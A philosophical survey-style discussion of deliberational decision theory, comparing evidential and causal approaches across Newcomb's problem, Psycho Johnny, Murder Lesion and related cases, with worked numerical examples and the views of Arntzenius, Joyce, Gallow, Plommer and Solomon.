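Even for agents with complete self-knowledge, the agreement between evidential and causal deliberation may not extend beyond Newcomb's problem. Khan applies Huttegger's method to a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth 10, death 0, and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1. The evidential agent has one credence that Death will be in Aleppo given that she stays and another given that she flees, and the two options tie when these credences add up to 0.9. If the credences approach each other at the same speed, which Khan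 finds plausible, their sum never changes. An agent who starts with a sum above 0.9 ends up certain to stay, and one who starts below 0.9 ends up certain to flee. A causal agent who deliberates instead ends up undecided, with a credence somewhat below one half in fleeing. The evidential agent would match her only if the two conditional credences changed at exactly the right relative speeds. In Newcomb's problem, the tie depends on the difference between the conditional credences, so closing the gap always takes the agent past the tie.

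Evidential deliberation can therefore end in one-boxing, in two-boxing or just short of one-boxing, depending on how the correlation between act and prediction changes. The causal agent ends up two-boxing in all three models because she values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the gap is. This makes the causal result more robust, although an evidentialist will say that it is robust only because the causal formula leaves out relevant evidence. Huttegger adds that if the gap stays open, a causal agent has to admit that something besides her reasons influences her choice, so she "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons".

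### Preferences the agent can see changing

Arntzenius has a separate argument against evidential theory, based on his view that a rational agent shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decisions. His principle of Desire Reflection requires her to find an option exactly as desirable now as she expects to find it later. He relies only on a weaker version, Weak Desire Reflection, which says that merely updating on new evidence should not lead her to violate Desire Reflection. To support the weaker principle, he imagines a friend who starts with your credences and utilities, learns something more, and may advise you but not tell you what he has learned. Surely you should follow his advice, and Arntzenius thinks you should likewise follow the advice of your better informed future self.

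He then describes a small Newcomb problem. Mary can take a box that contains either $10 or nothing, or take it together with a box that contains $1. The predictor is 90 percent reliable, so the evidential expected utilities are:

One-boxing: 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $0 = $9

Two-boxing: 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2

Mary types her choice into a computer. Before anyone carries it out, she sees what is in the boxes, and by then she is no longer certain what she typed. If the first box is empty, she values one-boxing at $0 and two-boxing at $1. If it contains $10, she values them at $10 and $11. So when she makes her choice, she knows that she will soon prefer two-boxing, whatever she sees.

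Suppose she initially thinks she is equally likely to choose either way, so her credence in the $10 is 0.5. She expects that after looking she will, on average, value one-boxing at $5 and two-boxing at $6. A causal agent with the same credences already assigns these values, so she satisfies the principle. The evidential agent instead values one-boxing at $9 and two-boxing at $2. Arntzenius traces the difference to the credences each theory uses. Belief Reflection applies to an agent's credences in the states, but the same requirement doesn't generally hold for her credences conditional on her acts.

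One might object that expected utilities make no sense for a choice Mary has already made. Arntzenius replies that she still has the credences and utilities needed to calculate them. He also offers a variant in which Mary shares a bank account with Rosie and sees what is in the boxes but doesn't know what Rosie has chosen.

An evidentialist could accept that Mary's preferences will change and deny that this is a fault. Her choice is evidence about the $10 only until she looks and sees whether the money is there. She knows in advance that an informed friend would recommend both boxes whatever he saw, so she would learn nothing from his advice about what is in them. But if Mary could look before choosing, she would expect to take both boxes and get only $2 on average, so she would pay up to $7 not to look. It seems odd for a rational agent to pay to avoid relevant evidence. None of this affects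 an evidential agent whose gap has closed, since she values the acts as a causal agent does.

### If one-boxers end up richer

Evidentialists object in turn that if two-boxing were the smarter choice, two-boxers would not end up poorer. With a 90 percent reliable predictor, one-boxers get $900,000 on average and two-boxers get $101,000, and everyone can see this in advance.

Lewis answers that two-boxers never had the chance to take a million. The money wasn't in the box when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people he expected to choose irrationally. But Lewis concludes that the dispute is a standoff, because evidentialists can consistently reject this answer. If a reliable predictor announces that he will richly reward some choice, it becomes rational by evidential standards. An evidentialist therefore can't knowingly face a predictor who richly rewards what she considers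 irrational.

Arntzenius replies with a case in which evidential agents foreseeably do worse. He returns to Harry's choice between betting on the Yankees, the 90 percent favourites, and betting on the Red Sox, but now Mary is betting, and before each bet a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet is worth $2 to her and the Yankees bet $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet is worth −$1 and the Yankees bet −$2. As an evidential agent, she therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of $0.70 a bet. A causal agent who keeps 90 percent credence in a Yankees win always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of $0.70.

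In a footnote, Arntzenius assumes that the causal agent has no credences about which bet she will make, but his deliberational theory requires them. Suppose she has such credences and hears that she will lose her bet. The surer she is that she will bet on the Yankees, the surer she must be that the Red Sox will win, which makes the Yankees bet look worse. Likewise, the Red Sox bet looks worse the surer she is that she will make it. So it isn't clear that a deliberational causal agent would make the $0.70.

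Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, argue that Arntzenius's case is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that present acts affect the past. They also argue that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong population of acts. Schwarz reports in *Why ain'cha rich?* that Ahmed's later book holds that what matters is what the agent can foresee from her evidence when she chooses. Among people who have been told that they will win, Red Sox bettors make a dollar more than Yankees bettors, and among people who have been told that they will lose, Red Sox bettors lose a dollar less. Yankees bettors do better overall only because they are told more often that they will win.

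Causalists argue similarly that in Newcomb's problem two-boxers do better whether the opaque box is full or empty, and that one-boxers come out ahead overall only because more of them have full boxes. Ahmed compares people who have the same evidence, while Schwarz compares people who face the same facts outside their control. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his choice of comparison without begging the question, and thinks that Ahmed can't either. This seems right, so neither comparison of winnings should persuade the other side.

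Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, looks for a case that avoids Ahmed's complaint. An agent sees how a coin lands and publicly says "up" or "down". A demon who has predicted her strategy then guesses how the coin landed. If it lands heads, she should say "up" on every theory. If it lands tails, she should say "down" on evidential theory, because this is worth 44 to her and "up" only 34. But the demon can then infer from her answer how the coin landed, so she never gets the 400 she would receive if it landed heads and he guessed wrong. She averages 42. An agent who follows Dmitri Gallow's causal theory always says "up" and averages 127, even though she has the same evidence as the evidential agent when the coin lands tails.

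Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is correct. If the payoff of 400 were reduced to less than 60, the evidential agent would do better on average, although neither theory's advice would change. The case wouldn't help Arntzenius either, because on Weatherson's reading, Arntzenius's theory agrees with the evidential one here, so its followers would also average 42.

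## Using the procedure where every choice undermines itself

In Newcomb's problem, deliberation changes how much a causal agent expects to win, but never which act she prefers. In other problems it can change both. To find out which kind of problem she faces, an agent with two available acts can plot the causal expected utility of one minus that of the other against her credence that she will do the first. If her credences in the states conditional on her acts stay fixed, the graph is a straight line, so she only has to calculate its two ends, where she is certain that she won't do the first act and certain that she will.

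| Problem | Act | Advantage if she is sure she won't do it | Advantage if she is sure she will | Where deliberation ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,000 | Two-boxing |
| Psycho Johnny | Pushing a button | 10 | −89 | Credence 10/99 in pushing |
| Matching boxes | Taking box A | −$70 | $90 | Box A or box B |

If the line never crosses zero, whether or not it is flat, one act is better throughout and deliberation ends with that act. If the line falls through zero, the agent raises her credence in the act when she is to the left of the crossing and lowers it when she is to the right. She is stable only at the crossing, where her decision is mixed, meaning that both acts keep positive credence. If the line rises through zero, she moves away from the crossing and ends up certain of one act. Gallow calls decisions of the falling kind self-frustrating and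 decisions of the rising kind self-reinforcing in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*.

The matching boxes are an example of the rising line. A predictor who is right 90 percent of the time has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he expected the agent to take, and box A comes with an extra $10. If q is the agent's credence that she will take A, then A's advantage over B is 160q − 70 dollars, which is zero at q = 7/16. If she starts above 7/16, she ends up certain of A and expects $100. If she starts below it, she ends up certain of B and expects $90. As Gallow notes, the advice of Skyrms and Joyce can therefore depend on where the agent starts. Arntzenius's advice doesn't depend on this, because he requires an ideal agent to be in one of the best equilibria, which here means taking A.

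### Psycho Johnny

Arntzenius takes his example of a falling line from Andy Egan. Johnny can push a button that kills all psychopaths. Pushing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pushing it is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but it is 0.9 given that he pushes and 0 given that he doesn't.

If c is his credence that he is a psychopath, pushing is worth 10 − 110c. At first this is 8.9, so he decides to push. Once he is sure that he will, c rises to 0.9 and pushing is worth −89. If he then becomes sure that he won't push, c drops to 0 and pushing is worth 10, so neither act is ratifiable.

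Suppose he deliberates gradually instead. If x is his credence that he will push, then c = 0.9x and pushing is worth 10 − 99x. The two acts tie when x is 10/99, or about 10 percent, and c is 1/11. His initial c of 1 percent corresponds to x = 1/90. Under the Nash map with k = 100, x rises to 0.091, 0.099 and 0.101 over three rounds, while the value of pushing falls from 8.9 to 0.98, 0.19 and 0.04. With k = 10, x overshoots to 0.47 in the first round and then comes back down.

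The numbers here differ from those in Arntzenius's paper, where −80 appears instead of −89 and the equilibrium is a credence of 9/110 in being a psychopath and 10/110 in pushing. Those numbers don't follow from his own figures. At a credence of 9/110 in being a psychopath, pushing would still be worth 1, so Johnny would still have a reason to raise his credence in pushing. These errors don't affect the argument.

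### Murder Lesion

Joyce's 2012 paper uses another of Egan's cases. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. She is a good shot, but a brain lesion causes people both to attempt murder and to miss. In Joyce's version, a hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. If she misses exactly when she has the lesion, the expected value of shooting is 10 minus 40 times her credence that she has it, so shooting and not shooting are tied when this credence is 0.25.

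Her credence in shooting at that point depends on the correlation. Suppose she starts out 20 percent confident that she has the lesion, and thinks that she would shoot with probability 0.8 if she had it and 0.1 if she didn't. Her credence in the lesion is then 2/3 given that she shoots and 1/19 given that she doesn't. At equilibrium, her credence in the lesion is 0.25. If the conditional credences in the lesion stay fixed, her equilibrium credence in shooting is 9/28, or about 0.32. If she instead holds fixed her credences in shooting given the lesion and given no lesion, it is 0.275.

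Joyce then changes one payoff, so that Mary gains 1 from a miss instead of losing 30. Shooting is now better whether or not she has the lesion. Her choice is still equally strong evidence of the lesion, and as she becomes surer that she will shoot, the advantage of shooting falls from about 9.5, but only to 4. Deliberation therefore ends with her certain to shoot, just as it ends in two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A correlation between act and state makes a decision unstable only if the evidence from the agent's own choice can reverse her ranking of the acts.

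### Full Information

Arntzenius requires equilibrium in order to prevent regret. Joyce instead relies on a principle he calls Full Information, which requires an agent to use any free information relevant to her decision before she acts. Johnny has such information, because he begins with a credence of only 1/90 in pushing, although he values it at 8.9 and regards himself as someone who does what he thinks best. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) presents this as an inconsistency in the agent's beliefs. Johnny can correct it by raising his credence in pushing, but the higher credence is evidence that he is a psychopath, which he must also take into account. He must keep correcting his credences unless the acts are tied in value.

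The principle makes no difference to the choice in Newcomb's problem, because the agent would take both boxes even if she first learned for certain whether the million was there. If her credence in the million is p, she expects p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 with or without that information. If Johnny could learn for certain whether he was a psychopath before choosing, he would push only if he wasn't. At his initial credences he would expect 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 with the information and 8.9 without it, so the information is worth 1 to him. At equilibrium it is worth about 9. He learns much less from deliberating than he would from a diagnosis, but deliberating can still reverse his preference.

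### What the agent may do at equilibrium

Arntzenius and Joyce recommend the same credences to Johnny, but they disagree about what these credences are for.

Arntzenius borrows the idea of a mixed decision from game theory, where it usually means deciding to do certain acts with certain probabilities. He doubts that Johnny can do this. People rarely have a chance device that can make a choice for them, and if Johnny had one he would face a different problem, with infinitely many settings to choose from. So for Arntzenius, making a mixed decision is just ending rational deliberation with certain credences about what one will do. On this view decision theory evaluates credences rather than acts, which he admits is "odd, to say the least". Johnny should be about 10 percent confident that he will push, but the theory doesn't determine whether he should push.

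Joyce does evaluate acts, and he needs no amendment to causal decision theory. At equilibrium both acts have maximal causal expected utility, so Johnny may do either. If he pushes, he will become confident that he is a psychopath and wish he hadn't. He can foresee this regret, but Joyce denies that it makes pushing irrational. Joyce's view seems more useful for someone who must either push the button or not. Arntzenius's way of avoiding regret also works only while Johnny stays undecided.

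Plommer argues that the procedure fails even in these cases. He imagines that an animal shelter is about to send you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be cats or dogs. You agree to bet $100 that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. Each bet on Tim is fair by itself, so the average of their values is zero. But you are certain to lose, because brothers are the same species. The average ignores the correlation between which bet you make and whether it wins.

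The value of the status quo is the same kind of average. At equilibrium Johnny values both acts at 0, so their average is 0. But he has credence 1/11 that he will push and is a psychopath, and 1/99 that he will push and isn't. If he values these outcomes at −100 and 10, his mixed decision is worth about −9, so he would prefer to commit himself to either act. Plommer proves the same for every mixed decision in a self-frustrating choice between two acts, as long as the conditional credences stay fixed. The result doesn't hold if the predictor can foresee the probabilities the agent settles on but not what she finally does.

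This difficulty does not arise in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing adds the same $1,000 whatever is in the opaque box, so the status quo equals what the agent actually expects to receive.

Plommer still accepts the equilibrium credences, for Joyce's reasons. He concludes that Joyce was wrong to permit mixed acts as well as pure ones, but right not to require ratifiability, since no decision available to Johnny is ratifiable. He is less satisfied about how Johnny is supposed to act, because if Johnny notices his hand moving towards the button, his credence in pushing rises above 10/99, and he then prefers not to push.

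In a 2018 chapter on Newcomb problems and similar cases, Joyce answers that the agent should irrevocably "pick". Picking means selecting among equally good acts in a way that isn't sensitive to differences in their utility, so a last-minute change in the utilities doesn't interrupt it. In a review of the book containing the chapter, titled *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow finds this hard to accept. Gallow describes an agent choosing between two vials. A predictor who is 60 percent reliable has poisoned the one he expected her to choose. She can pay a pittance to let a coin he can't predict decide which vial she drinks. At Joyce's equilibrium each vial seems to offer a 50 percent chance of survival, so she shouldn't pay. But if she picks, she has only a 40 percent chance of surviving, because the predictor anticipates picks too.

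Joyce agrees that she should pay if her alternative is to leave the pick to her future self. He treats the original choice differently because her only options there are the left vial, the right vial and the coin, and picking isn't one of them. Gallow replies that in both cases the pick lies in the future and is equally likely to kill her. Joyce's position is consistent, but it has the agent hand the decision to a process that she would pay to avoid if it were one of her options.

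### Acting before equilibrium

Egan thought Mary should decide not to shoot rather than end up undecided. In his original version, where a miss has a utility of −10, he and the people he asked found this clear. He argued that causal decision theory endorses shooting because Mary initially thinks she lacks the lesion, even though anyone who shoots should expect to miss.

Armendt replies that the theory endorses shooting only while Mary has those initial beliefs. Once she expects to shoot and therefore to miss, it endorses refraining, so Egan has applied the earlier advice to the later beliefs. Armendt also suspects that the intuition comes from taking one step of deliberation and stopping. If Mary takes another step, she sees that her decision to refrain is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, which makes shooting attractive again. Joyce suggests that framing and loss aversion may influence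 people's reaction to the case.

This defence doesn't require the agent to reach equilibrium. Armendt holds that she should maximise causal expected utility by her current beliefs whenever deliberation ends, whether she has reached equilibrium, run out of time or got tired. Full Information doesn't require her to keep deliberating when that takes time she could spend on other things. If she recognises that deliberation would end in a tie, she can skip the calculation and pick. Armendt thinks Arntzenius and Joyce could also endorse this shortcut, and would have trouble applying their theories to complicated problems without it.

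Gallow objects to theories whose advice shifts in this way, arguing that a permission that disappears whenever someone uses it isn't a genuine permission. Armendt regards the second piece of advice as an update based on new evidence, not a retraction of the first. This is surely right when the adviser learns something from outside, but it is less convincing when the adviser has learned only that someone is about to follow the advice.

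### When there is a safe option

Spencer and Wells's case of the $40 envelope and the two boxes is harder for the deliberational theory, because deliberation leads the agent away from taking the envelope, which they consider the rational act. The predictor put $50 in each box if he expected her to take the envelope. One of the boxes always looks better to her than the envelope, so her credence in taking the envelope falls to zero.

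Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, attributes the envelope's appeal to risk aversion. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which an agent values an act by taking its worst outcome and adding each improvement on it, weighted by a function of her probability of doing at least that well. In Solomon's example the function squares the probability. Suppose her credence is 0.5 that the predictor expected the envelope and 0.25 for each box. Each box then has a 0.75 chance of holding at least $50 and a 0.25 chance of holding $100. A risk-neutral agent values a box at $50, but the risk-averse agent values it at 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = $31.25, so she prefers the envelope. If she deliberates and the predictor is 90 percent reliable, she reaches equilibrium with credence 0.85 in taking the envelope and 0.07 in taking each box.

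Risk aversion can also remove a crossing. Solomon considers a version of the button case with payoffs of 100 and −1,000, in which the agent is 5 percent confident that he is a psychopath even if he doesn't push. With the same attitude to risk, he values pushing at −7.25 when he is sure he won't push, and the value falls as he becomes more confident that he will. Not pushing is then stable, as Egan's intuition requires.

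Solomon takes no position on whether this kind of risk aversion is rational. If it isn't, he thinks causal decision theorists should explain the intuition away. Risk aversion also doesn't help when the safer-looking option is a coin toss, as in a case of Arif Ahmed's that resembles the one with the vials, because every option then has the same worst outcome and the same chance of avoiding it.

Solomon also applies the idea to a case of Spencer's, in which the agent can either accept $35 or go on to face the boxes and the envelope. A risk-neutral causal agent accepts the $35, because she expects that otherwise she would take a box and probably find it empty, even though she could take the $40 in the envelope. He says that a risk-averse agent would go on, since she expects to take the envelope, but this holds only if she is sure enough that she will. If she gives her later choices the equilibrium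 credences above, she has about a 13 percent chance of getting nothing. By her own squared weighting, going on is then worth only about $30, so she too would accept the $35.

### Small changes and the Sure Thing Principle

Lauro and Huttegger (2020), in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, raise a different worry about applying the procedure. A dynamical system is structurally unstable if a very small change to it can alter its behaviour qualitatively. For example, when the advantage line for two acts lies exactly on zero, every set of act credences is an equilibrium, but if one act's payoff rises by a cent, only certainty of that act remains stable. Lauro and Huttegger argue that such considerations, together with decision instability, undermine an argument against causal decision theory by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden. Newcomb's problem and Psycho Johnny are structurally stable,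 since a small change in the payoffs leaves two-boxing ahead throughout in the first and only shifts the point at which Johnny is undecided in the second.

Gallow identifies a more general drawback. According to the Sure Thing Principle, if an agent's choice has no effect on whether some event occurs, and two acts are equally rational supposing it doesn't occur, then she should rank them as she would supposing it does. Gallow proves, from some modest further assumptions, that no theory whose advice depends only on the payoffs and the credences in states conditional on acts can satisfy this principle.

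An extension of Johnny's case shows the conflict with the Sure Thing Principle. Suppose a fair coin has already decided what the button does. If it landed heads, the button works as before, and if it landed tails, pushing simply earns him 1. Both acts are permissible at equilibrium if he supposes heads, but only pushing is permissible if he supposes tails, so by the Sure Thing Principle he should push. But when he doesn't know how the coin landed, pushing is worth 5.5 − 49.5x, which still changes from positive to negative at x = 1/9. Both acts therefore keep positive credence at equilibrium, and a theory that permits every such act also permits him not to push.

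Gallow says that the proof covers Arntzenius's theory and that the theories of Skyrms and Joyce also violate the principle, even though their advice can depend on the agent's starting point. Armendt's version satisfies it, because he ranks the acts by whatever credences Johnny has at the time. If Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath makes the acts tie given heads, pushing ranks higher because it would earn him an extra 1 given tails.
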